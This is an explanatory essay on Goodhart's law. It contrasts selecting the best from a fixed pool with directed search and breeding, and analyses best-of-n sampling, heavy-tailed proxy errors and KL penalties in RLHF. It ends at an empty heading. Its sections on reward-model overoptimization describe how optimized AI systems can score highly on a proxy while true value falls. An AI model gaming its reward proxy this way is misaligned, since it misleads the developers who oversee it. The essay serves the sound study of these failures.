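# Selecting from a fixed population versus optimizing to create new extreme points

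## What does "the tails come apart" mean, and what does it assume?

"The tails come apart" means that when two measures of the same candidates are correlated, but not perfectly, the candidate that ranks highest on one seldom ranks highest on the other. The tails are the far ends of a distribution, where the extreme cases are. This common pattern matters whenever someone picks a winner by a score that only partly tracks what they want, as when an employer hires based on a test or a donor ranks charities by their estimated effect. The score is a *proxy*, and what the chooser wants from the candidates is their *true value*.

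AI researchers took an interest in the pattern because developers build AI systems by maximizing proxies. Developers who want helpful answers can't write a formula for helpfulness, so they train the system on something measurable, such as the ratings of human judges. How much the best-scoring behavior can differ from the best behavior depends a lot on whether the optimizer picks among existing candidates, which is the only case the original argument covered, or constructs new ones.

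### Lewis's argument

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), an essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with examples from sport. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6'7", but many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the NBA. Fast serves help win tennis matches, but the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time. Similarly, the highest earners tend to be very intelligent but not the most intelligent.

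Each case might have its own explanation. Perhaps very tall players lose agility, or players who work on their serve neglect the rest of their game. Lewis thought such hidden trade-offs were common, but the pattern turned up in too many places for them to explain all of it. His general explanation starts from a scatter plot. Two correlated measures, such as a baseball's speed as it leaves the pitcher's hand and its speed as it crosses the plate, usually give a cloud of points shaped like a tilted ellipse, which is thinner when the correlation is stronger. The upper right end of the ellipse is rounded, so its rightmost point is not its highest point. With enough data points to fill out that end, the candidate who scores highest on one measure is not the one who scores highest on the other.

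A reader commenting under *Why the tails come apart* objected that the ellipse describes the pattern without explaining it. The cause is the other factors that affect the outcome, which Lewis illustrated with a toy model. Suppose wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, and both count equally. Neither trait predicts the other, and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each can be measured in *standard deviations*, a unit of spread. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 740 is more than three above it.

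Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. Their intelligence doesn't make them more conscientious, so as a group they are average in conscientiousness, and there is only about a 20% chance that any of them is two or more standard deviations above average. Around 500 people, by Lewis's count, are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 11 of them should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. If wealth is the sum of the two traits, each of those 11 scores at least 5, while the typical member of the smarter group scores 4. The highest score is also expected to be greater among the 500, at about 6.0, than among the ten, at about 5.5. The smarter group is still richer on average, but it is too small to contain many people who are also very conscientious.

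Another commenter emphasized the size of the pool, using basketball as an example. The commenter compared the ten best players among the 1,000 tallest young American adults with the ten best among the next 100,000 tallest, and estimated that the two teams would be about equally good, because an average height advantage of about four inches roughly offsets a pool a hundred times larger. If the second pool were another thirty times larger, the shorter team would clearly win.

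### A worked example

*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 each quantity fixes the other exactly, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The textbook chapter *Joint Normal Distributions* covers the case where the two quantities are jointly normal, which gives Lewis's ellipse. In that case, a candidate who scores x standard deviations above average on one measure is expected to score ρx standard deviations above average on the other, where ρ is the correlation. The candidate's actual score varies around that expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) in the same units.

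We also need the expected top score in a pool. No exact formula exists, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a good approximation for n normal draws: (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. For 1,000 candidates, this is 3.24 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.8, the top scorer's expected true value is 0.8 × 3.24, or 2.59. The best true value in the pool should also be about 3.24, but a different candidate usually has it.

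| Candidates | Expected top proxy score | Expected true value of that candidate | Expected best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 4.86 |

(For a million candidates the approximation gives 4.87, a shade too high.)

The top scorer's true value falls short of both its score and the true value of the best candidate available. Both gaps widen as the pool grows, from 0.65 standard deviations at a thousand candidates to 0.97 at a million. But the top scorer is still very good, and it gets better as the pool grows. Its expected true value is 2.59 standard deviations above average at a thousand candidates, which is in the top half of one percent. At a million it is 1.3 higher, at 3.89, a level that about one candidate in 20,000 reaches. The spread around the expected value is 0.6, so a top scorer out of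 a thousand would have to fall more than four times that far below expectation to be no better than average, which almost never happens.

Lewis drew the practical conclusion himself. The charity that looks best is probably not the best, but nobody knows which of the others is, so the one that looks best remains the right bet. The lesson he took was to be less confident. (His own numerical illustration contains a slip, which a commenter caught. Four standard deviations on the predictor shrink to an expected two on the outcome when the correlation is 0.5, and not, as the essay has it, when the *squared* correlation is 0.5.)

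Whether the same candidate ranks first on both the proxy and the true value is therefore a poor test of the proxy. Gwern simulated how often this happens in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about one half with only a dozen candidates. With 100 candidates, a chance of one half requires a correlation of about 0.91. With a million, the same candidate almost never ranks first on both, even at 0.95. For any correlation short of perfect, the chance falls toward zero as the pool grows, while the expected true value of the proxy's top candidate keeps rising. Gwern warns against concluding that A doesn't matter to B because the best on A is not the best on B, since this would happen in a large enough pool even at a correlation of 0.9999.

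### What the argument takes for granted

These reassuring numbers describe a *fixed population*, a set of candidates that exists before anyone applies the proxy. The applicants grew up and went to school before the test, which only sorts them. This limits how far selection can go. In a pool of a million, the top score will be near five standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve produces a candidate at ten less than once in 10²³ draws, so the pool will almost certainly not contain one.

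The proxy therefore did not shape the candidates. If applicants had spent years cramming for this test, their scores would partly reflect the cramming, and a correlation measured on earlier applicants might no longer apply. The toy model also assumes that nobody games the score. Its errors are random, so a candidate whose score overstates its value got that score by luck, not by exploiting a weakness in the test.

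The argument also assumes that the relation between proxy and true value is the same everywhere, so that a correlation measured over ordinary candidates also holds among extreme ones. This can be checked for Lewis's example of intelligence and income, because the Nordic armies gave cognitive tests to most young men. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares Swedish test results with later wages and finds that average ability hardly rises across the top tenth of earners. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary note, repeats the comparison with Finnish conscripts and finds no plateau. Finnish men in the top one percent of earnings averaged the 80th percentile on the cognitive test, 12 points higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö find a similar pattern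 in Norway, according to their paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

The Finnish curve climbs more steeply near the top, which is roughly what the bell-curve model predicts, since neighboring percentiles lie further apart there. The Swedish plateau does depart from the model. Finland also departs from it, but in the opposite direction. The middle half of Finnish test scores spans about 1.5 standard deviations among the lower half of earners and only 0.9 at the top, whereas the model predicts a constant spread. Terviö had no firm explanation for the difference between the countries. So even in natural populations, where nobody is optimizing anything, a single correlation is not enough to predict what happens at the extreme, and predictions based on it can be wrong in either direction.

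The conclusion that the winner will still be very good assumes a bell curve. It can fail if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

When these assumptions break, the failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four effects, building on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant.

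**Regressional Goodhart** is the effect of selecting on a score that contains error, and it occurs with any inexact measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give "tails come apart" as another name for it. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so picking the highest proxy partly selects for high noise. The worked example fits this model exactly. Its correlation of 0.8 means the noise has three quarters of the spread of true value, and the winner among 1,000 then has a raw score of about 4.05, of which 2.59 is true value and 1.46 is noise. Someone who took the raw score at face value would overestimate the winner's true value by more than half, but would still have chosen well.

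**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and true value no longer holds. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so the correlation between height and basketball skill among ordinary men is no use for predicting his skill. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that fits well only within the observed range. In other cases, the system itself behaves differently past some boundary. For example, wind speed increases with height differently near the ground than it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

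A small change to the bell-curve example shows how much this can matter. Keep the correlation of 0.8, but suppose that all possible candidates lie within a wide disc centered on the average, with proxy score on the horizontal axis and true value on the vertical axis. Few candidates fall near the edge, so the measured correlation is still about 0.8. At first, drawing more candidates raises both the proxy score and the true value of the top-scoring candidate. With enough draws, however, the top-scoring candidate lies at the disc's far right, where true value can only be about average.

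**Causal Goodhart** requires someone to intervene. A teacher who wants pupils to learn but raises their grades by altering the grade book changes the proxy without improving learning. A less obvious example is a company that uses wind measurements to choose the best site for windmills, then builds so many there that they slow the wind. Merely choosing among existing pupils or sites by their scores does not have this effect.

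**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with its own goals, who exploits or breaks the link between proxy and true value. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. An agent can also do damage without changing the proxy. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent favors cases in which its own goal correlates with the regulator's measurement error. This gains the agent nothing on average over the full set of cases. But the regulator keeps only the high scorers, which tend to have large errors, so the remaining cases serve the agent's goal.

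*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) criticizes this scheme, questioning whether the regressional effect belongs under Goodhart's law and finding "adversarial" too broad to be of much use. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, classifies the causes differently. The first objection has some force, because regressional Goodhart behaves so differently from the other three effects. In the bell-curve model, selecting harder always yields more true value, though less than the scores suggest. With the other effects, pushing harder on the proxy can bring no gain or do harm. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe recent efforts to formally separate the helpful cases from the harmful ones.

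An AI developer who has a system write a hundred draft answers and keeps the one with the highest score is choosing from something very like Lewis's pool. If the developer instead trains the system repeatedly on that score, the training changes which answers the system produces, and it may come to write answers that the untrained system would practically never have written. The question is whether such optimization produces the regressional Goodhart effect, which Lewis's argument describes, or one of the kinds that his assumptions rule out.

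## How does picking from a list differ from making something new?

An employer reading job applications and an engineer adjusting a design on a computer both keep the option that scores highest. The engineer creates new options by changing the design, while the employer chooses from a finished list and can't hire anyone better than the best applicant on it.

A developer who samples answers from a language model isn't limited to a fixed list and can generate as many candidates as the budget allows. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the simplest version, *best-of-n sampling*, in which the developer draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distribution the candidates come from, called the *base distribution*, stays the same, so every candidate is one that the model might have produced anyway.

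A chicken breeder scores a flock, lets the best birds reproduce, and then scores their chicks. The breeder still uses the score only to accept or reject birds, and the chicks vary at random. But each round's winners produce the next round's candidates, so the chicks' scores drift upward. After enough generations, the breeder gets birds that the original flock would practically never have produced. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this case in a footnote as an important form of selection pressure.

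In *directed search*, the score also guides what to try next. A gradient method calculates how a small change in each adjustable number of a design would affect the score, moves all the numbers in the direction that helps, and repeats. A planning program, such as a chess engine, works out where possible moves lead and follows the sequences that score best. Neither method relies on a good candidate turning up by chance.

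In a finished list or a series of repeated draws, a winner with a score of 4 is statistically just like any other candidate from the same source with a score of 4. Drawing more candidates makes high scores more common among the winners, but it doesn't change the relation between score and true value. If someone has measured that relation across the whole range of scores, the measurement applies to the winners too. This may not hold for breeding and directed search, because they change where the candidates come from.

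### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) draws a similar-sounding distinction that is well known in AI safety but divides the cases differently. It sorts optimizers into two clusters. A *selection* process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only the final output matters. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a solution and scores it. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path, so every steering decision matters and the missile can't go back to fly a better route.

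Demski started from a measure by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who quantified optimization by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. For a selection process, this is fairly objective, since anyone can compare its output with a randomly chosen option. For a missile, the alternatives are flights that never happened, so someone has to decide which of them to count.

Many systems use both selection and control. A chess program is a controller in the game because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching thousands of possible continuations. Demski tried several ways to make the boundary precise. The closest was that only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. Natural selection was a counterexample because it runs live in the world, yet it still seemed to Demski an obvious case of selection.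 Demski ends the essay "still somewhat confused".

David Manheim replied that the cases form something of a continuum, using rocket building as an example. Early on, engineers may be able to solve directly for the best design without searching, an extreme case that Manheim added to the scheme. Next they search through simulated designs. Then they build real rockets and test them, often to destruction, returning to the simulation after each test. Once the rocket is in flight, the only kind of optimization left is control. Each trial costs more than at the stage before, and by the end there is no second try. Manheim placed gradient descent between selection and control because each step starts where the last one ended, though he counted nearly all of its practical uses as selection.

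"Selection" in Demski's sense therefore covers more than picking from a list. A one-time filter is the simplest case, but the category also includes natural selection and the algorithms that train neural networks. All four procedures can fall within it. Lewis's assumptions hold for only part of this category, because they fail once the score influences which candidates come into existence. For his argument, "selection" has to mean only scoring candidates that already exist, or that come independently from a fixed source, and keeping the best.

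### Ten thousand small changes

A worked example shows how much further directed search can go. Suppose a design has 10,000 features that vary independently, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy P is the sum of all the features divided by 100. (The divisor is the square root of 10,000, which gives P a standard deviation of 1 as well.)

The best of a million randomly sampled designs has an expected score of 4.86. Its features are on average only about 0.05 standard deviations higher than usual. Drawing more designs helps very little, since the expected best of ten billion is only about 6.45, according to calculations Gwern collected.

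Suppose a search raises every feature by half a standard deviation. The proxy rises by 10,000 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 50. No single feature is unusual, since about 31% of ordinary designs are more than half a standard deviation above average on any given one, but the combination almost never occurs by chance. A bell curve produces a value 50 standard deviations above the mean with a probability of roughly e^(−50²/2), or e^(−1250), so sampling would need about e^1250 draws, a number with more than 540 digits. A search could find the right direction by nudging each feature once and checking whether the score rises, which takes about 10,000 evaluations. A gradient gives all 10,000 directions in one calculation.

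How far the search can raise the proxy depends on how many features can move independently. If the 10,000 features formed 100 groups whose members always moved together, raising every feature by half a standard deviation would raise the proxy by only 5 of its own standard deviations. Picking the best of a few million random draws would raise it as much.

The new design's true value depends on how true value relates to the proxy at such an extreme score. Suppose true value is 0.8P plus some random error at every score, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The new design then has an expected true value of 40, which is 10 less than its score. That shortfall is much larger than any that sampling produces, but the design is still far better than anything sampling could find. Suppose instead that the relation curves slightly, so that true value is 0.8P − 0.05P² plus the same error.

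| How the design was found | Proxy score P | True value if 0.8P | True value if 0.8P − 0.05P² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 draws | 3.24 | 2.59 | 2.07 |
| Best of a million draws | 4.86 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
| Best of ten billion draws | 6.45 | 5.16 | 3.08 |
| Every feature raised by half a standard deviation | 50 | 40 | −85 |

Among ordinary designs the two cases look almost the same, and the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.80 in both. Even with the bend, drawing more candidates keeps improving the true value of the one selected. True value peaks at P = 8, and sampling would need more than 10¹⁵ draws to get there, so nobody who only samples would see it fall. The search goes past the peak. This is the form of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Someone fits a simple curve because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and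 optimization then moves to a region where those terms are large.

A standard regression on the true values of a thousand random designs would detect this bend, though with a hundred designs it probably would not. A bend of 0.02 would usually go undetected even with a thousand, but it would still lower the true value at P = 50 from 40 to −10. The relation could also bend upward, and an upward bend of 0.05 would make the new design worth 165. Data from inside the population can't settle the new design's value, because small differences within the population become enormous far outside it.

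Raising each feature by 0.08 standard deviations instead of 0.5 would have reached the peak true value of 3.2, slightly better than the best of ten billion draws.

### Same score, different route

In these examples, true value depends only on the score and random error, so how a design got its score doesn't matter, though in general it might. In *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart*, Scott Garrabrant (2019) wrote that he often thought of optimization as drawing many points and keeping the best, but suspected that this was a poor model of local search. To test this, he proposed finding points with the same proxy score by both methods and comparing their true values.

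One of the replies reports such an experiment. The "true" function was a small neural network, and the proxy was a second network trained to imitate it from only 50 examples. The experimenters drew a million random points, improved copies of them with 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and compared random and optimized points whose proxy scores fell in the same narrow band. The optimized points had fairly consistently lower true values. As a check, they also took the best of 100 random points, which, as expected, matched plain random sampling at equal proxy scores.

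Training the proxy to match the slopes of the true function instead of its values reversed the result. At equal scores, the gradient-found points were now better than the random ones. The experiment used tiny networks with made-up targets, so it can't show which result to expect in practice. It does show that the effect of a search depends on which errors the proxy has, and that two proxies for the same function can have different errors.

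Other replies suggested why. John Maxwell pointed out that if the proxy's errors form narrow spikes with broad bases, a gradient search will climb spikes that random sampling would rarely hit. Another commenter thought the shape of the landscape could instead favor gradient search. Water running downhill in the United States is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because much more land drains into the river. Similarly, designs for working rockets may be surrounded by many designs that almost work, while a design that merely fools the judge may be isolated, so local search would miss it.

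### What breeders found

Selective breeding falls between sampling and directed search, and it has more than a century of records. Breeders predict its progress, called the response, with a simple equation. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) gives it as: response = h² × selection differential. The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, and h², the *heritability*, is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on to their offspring.

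Suppose heritability is one half and the breeder keeps the top tenth of each generation. Those parents average about 1.75 standard deviations above their generation's mean, so the next generation's mean rises by about 0.88. At that pace, it would take 57 generations to gain 50 standard deviations. With a thousand animals in each generation, the breeder would score 57,000 animals to reach a level that sampling from the original population could never reach.

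The pace holds only if selection doesn't use up the variation. The usual assumption is that infinitely many genes each have a tiny effect. Hill calls this biologically unrealistic, but variation has lasted surprisingly well. Researchers in Illinois have been selecting maize for oil and protein since 1896. The starting plants had 4–6% oil, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize*, and after 100 generations the high line had 20% and the low line 1%. The low line has almost no room to fall further, but the high line was still responding when Hill wrote.

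*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) quotes the geneticist James Crow, who puts the gap between the high-oil and low-oil maize lines at about 32 times the original standard deviation. Hsu's explanation resembles the 10,000-feature example. If 10,000 genetic variants each push a trait slightly up or down, one standard deviation corresponds to roughly 100 extra favorable variants, and an individual with all the favorable variants would be about 100 standard deviations above average. This estimate ignores how common each variant is. In a toy model elsewhere in Hsu's notes, an average person carries 1,000 unfavorable variants and someone three standard deviations higher carries 900, so removing all 1,000 would add about 30 standard deviations. Hsu concludes that existing human variants could combine to produce intelligence far beyond anything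 in history. This assumes that the effects stay nearly linear well outside the measured range, as when true value is 0.8P everywhere. The maize results support that assumption for oil content, but each trait needs its own evidence.

Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, show both the benefits and the harms of breeding. In 2014, Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a comparison of three strains raised side by side on the same modern feed. Two came from flocks left unselected since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial broiler from 2005. Average weight at 56 days was 0.90 kg for the 1957 strain and 4.20 kg for the 2005 strain, figures that *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* repeats. The 2005 bird was therefore 4.7 times as heavy, an increase of about 370%, and the feed it needed for each gram of growth over the 56 days was a third lower,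 at 1.92 grams instead of 2.85. Reviews such as *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* give somewhat larger changes, with growth up by over 400% and feed per unit of growth down by 50%.

Breeding has still made chickens much heavier than sampling could. From the growth curves, Zuidhof and colleagues estimated mature weights of 2.4 kg for the 1957 strain, 3.6 kg for the 1978 strain and 7.1 kg for the 2005 strain. The increase from 1957 to 2005 is about 11 times the standard deviation among the 1957 birds. Farmers raise over 40 billion chickens a year, but if weights followed a bell curve, even the heaviest of 40 billion birds of the 1957 type would be less than seven standard deviations above average. Selecting on the proxy also continued to give the industry what it wanted, as the feed needed for a gram of breast meat fell by two thirds.

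Other traits suffered. Muscle grew faster than the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen, which can lead to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. *Prioritization of Farm Animal Welfare Issues Using Expert Consensus* cites a survey in which nearly a third of broilers walked poorly and 3.3% could not walk at all. Lame birds preferred feed containing a painkiller and walked better after eating it, so they were probably in pain. Growth also trades off against reproduction, and the parent birds have reproductive problems unless farmers severely restrict their food. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) finds the same pattern across livestock and traces it to breeding goals that favored growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare.

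Breeders have reversed some of these harms by changing what they select for, and *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) cautions that rapid growth does not inevitably cause the circulation to fail. In the trials that Hill summarizes, the fat content of broiler carcasses rose by about six percentage points between 1957 and 1991. Once breeders selected against fat, it stopped rising and fell slightly over the next decade, while the birds kept getting heavier. Leg quality and survival also improved after breeders put more emphasis on them in selection.

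Broiler chickens may already grow nearly as fast as they can. Hill was optimistic in 2010 about further improvement, but *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a broiler growing as fast as biology seems to allow would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's birds, which take about 34 days.

Breeders had an advantage over many directed searches because they worked with live birds, and each generation differed only slightly from the last. They could see birds going lame and change the goal. A gradient search on a computer can move much further in minutes, and only the score guides it unless someone stops to examine the intermediate designs.

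## How badly can picking from a fixed population go?

Best-of-n sampling can multiply the probability of any kind of outcome by at most n. Suppose a language model writes a certain kind of dangerous answer with probability p in each draw, and a developer draws n answers and returns one of them. The returned answer can be dangerous only if at least one of the n is, and the chance of that is at most np, the sum of the probabilities for each draw. If the model writes the dangerous answer once in a billion draws, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million uses. A gradient search, by contrast, can reach designs that random sampling would practically never produce.

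The limit holds for any proxy, because the argument doesn't depend on how the developer chooses. It would hold even if the person choosing wanted the dangerous answer. Similarly, best-of-n does at most n times as much damage on average as a single answer from the base distribution.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. When no two outputs have the same score, an output's chance of being selected is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that output and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If the highest-scoring output has probability p of being drawn, its F is 1 and its G is 1 − p, so its chance of being selected is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is very close to np when np is small. The outputs that the proxy ranks highest therefore become almost n times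 as likely, and they are still rarely selected only because a single draw so rarely produces them.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Researchers usually measure how far optimization has moved a model by the *KL divergence* between the new distribution and the base distribution. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new distribution makes an output, averaged over the outputs it produces, and is measured in nats. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so its KL divergence can't exceed log n.

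A closer calculation lowers this slightly. Each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. Best-of-n makes an output at rank u about nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and the average logarithm of that factor over the winners is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 nats for a thousand draws and 12.8 for a million. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, raising every feature by half a standard deviation moves the distribution by 1,250 nats.

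Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many draws the developer takes, the distribution can move by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, the distance it would move if the better output were always picked. The value given by the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the draws almost never repeat, as with long texts.

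### A good proxy with one rare mistake

The factor-of-n limit gives little protection against bad outputs that are uncommon but not extremely rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a model that can produce only three outputs.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
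| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks A above B correctly, but it gives its highest score to C, the worst of the three. Gans uses the example to show what can happen when developers train a model on a flawed score. Best-of-n fails in the same way. It selects C if any of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It selects B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ, and it selects A in all other cases.

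| Draws | Chance that C wins | Expected proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection helps, because it mostly replaces B with A. Quality peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 the developer would do better to return a single random draw. The proxy score rises throughout. The proxy is also excellent by the usual test, since its correlation with quality in the base distribution is 0.88. In the bell-curve model, quality would keep rising with n under a proxy that good. The factor-of-n limit still holds, but it caps the probability of selecting C at 20% when n = 10, and from n = 50 it sets no cap.

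Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of failure in general in *Whether or Where?*. The expected true value of the best-of-n winner depends only on the curve of average true value against proxy rank, and a larger n puts more weight on the top end of that curve. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of outputs. The expected true value can fall as n grows only if the curve turns down somewhere. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of outputs changes the expected true value by at most nδ times the range of true values. At n = 1,000, a defect in the top millionth of outputs therefore changes it by at most 0.1% of that range.

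This also limits what a developer can learn from testing. If true value is still rising at n = 1,000, it may fall by n = 1,000,000, and tests on a pool of a thousand can't rule that out. However, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true value has at most one turning point as n grows. If the curve has a single peak, a developer who can measure true value can keep raising n and stop at the first decline.

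### Light and heavy tails

In Gans's example, one particular output has a misleading score. When errors are instead random and unrelated to true value, the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true value plus an independent error. It treats selection as keeping only the candidates that score above a threshold, and examines how their average true value changes as the threshold rises.

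As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected items keeps rising if the error is light-tailed, as on a bell curve, and it rises without limit if true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, the average eventually falls back to that of the unselected population.

A large sum can come from two large parts or from one huge part. If two strangers' heights add up to 13 feet, both are probably tall, because one person of 7'6" is much rarer than two people of 6'6". But if two strangers' fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one is probably very rich and the other has ordinary means. A proxy score is the sum of a true value and an error. When the error follows a bell curve, a very high score usually combines a large error with a large true value. When the error is heavy-tailed, a single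 huge error usually accounts for nearly all of the score, and the true value is ordinary.

A rare glitch has the same effect in the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.8. If one candidate in 10,000, chosen at random, gets a score of 20 standard deviations whatever its true value, the correlation falls only to 0.78.

| Draws | True value of the winner, no glitch | True value of the winner, with the glitch |
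|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 2.35 |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | 3.51 | 0.00 |

A pool of 10,000 draws has a 63% chance of containing a glitched candidate, which then wins. A pool of 100,000 almost certainly contains one, and the winner is no better than a random candidate.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the heavy-tailed outcome, in which selection ends up no better than no selection. It can't end up worse if the errors are independent, because candidates with higher true value are always at least as likely to clear the threshold as those with lower true value. The ones that clear it therefore can't be worse on average than the population. Whether the outcome is a disaster depends on how bad the population is. If a developer relies on selection to make an unsafe model safe, for example, the model would remain unsafe.

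Laplace-distributed error is a middle case, in which large errors become rarer at a steady exponential rate, more slowly than on a bell curve. Gui and colleagues prove that when true value has an upper limit, the true value of the best-of-n pick approaches that limit with bell-curve error, levels off below it with Laplace error, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed error. In their simulations of up to 512 draws, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear decline at every correlation they tried. With the mildest of the heavy-tailed errors, true value was still rising at 512 draws, though in theory it must eventually fall.

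All of these results assume that good and bad candidates have errors of the same size. If the scores of bad candidates vary more, the most extreme scores will tend to belong to bad candidates, and even bell-curve error can make selection worse than random choice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this happens for problems with right and wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

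n = exp[(difference in average score)² ÷ 2(difference in standard deviation)²].

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, but wrong answers' scores have a larger standard deviation. If it is larger by half a point, the top wrong answer's score catches up with the top right answer's at about n = 7. If the difference is 0.3 points, this happens at about n = 260, and if it is 0.2 points, at about n = 270,000. A modest change in spread can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the problem.

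### Why a KL penalty may not help

When developers train a system by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the proxy is a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human judgments to score the system's outputs. Developers usually subtract from its score a penalty proportional to the system's KL divergence from the base model. They hope this will keep the system's outputs close to the kinds the reward model scores reliably.

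Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if scores are heavy-tailed. For any target, a system can have an average score above it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

Suppose the base model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A new system behaves just like the base model, except that once in 100,000 answers it gives one that scores above a million. Those rare answers raise the average score by at least 10. The base model would give such an answer with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the new system makes it 10¹³ times as likely. But in the KL divergence, the logarithm of that ratio, about 30, is weighted by the one-in-100,000 chance of such an answer, so the total is only about 0.0003 nats. True value hardly changes, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 are the same as before. If scores followed a bell curve, raising the average by 10 standard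 deviations would take at least 50 nats.

Best-of-n can't produce a system like this without at least 10¹³ draws. It can raise the probability of any single output by at most a factor of n, while a KL penalty restricts only an average. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analyze this difference using *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. Higher-order members of the family give more weight to the outputs whose probability has risen most. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a higher-order Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy score can rise, even for a class of heavy-tailed scores where a KL limit doesn't. Under best-of-n, the score grows no faster than a power of log n. In their experiments, some of which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order Rényi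 penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL penalties did.

The result about KL penalties proves that bad systems with a small divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case true value could grow too. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target, because they expect true value to then stay near that of the base model. If errors are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the penalty works as hoped, and relaxing it enough can raise true value to any level.

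Capping the score also prevents the failure, but it can create a different one. A stock-trading system that gets no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses has no reason to take them into account.

### Measurements of real reward models

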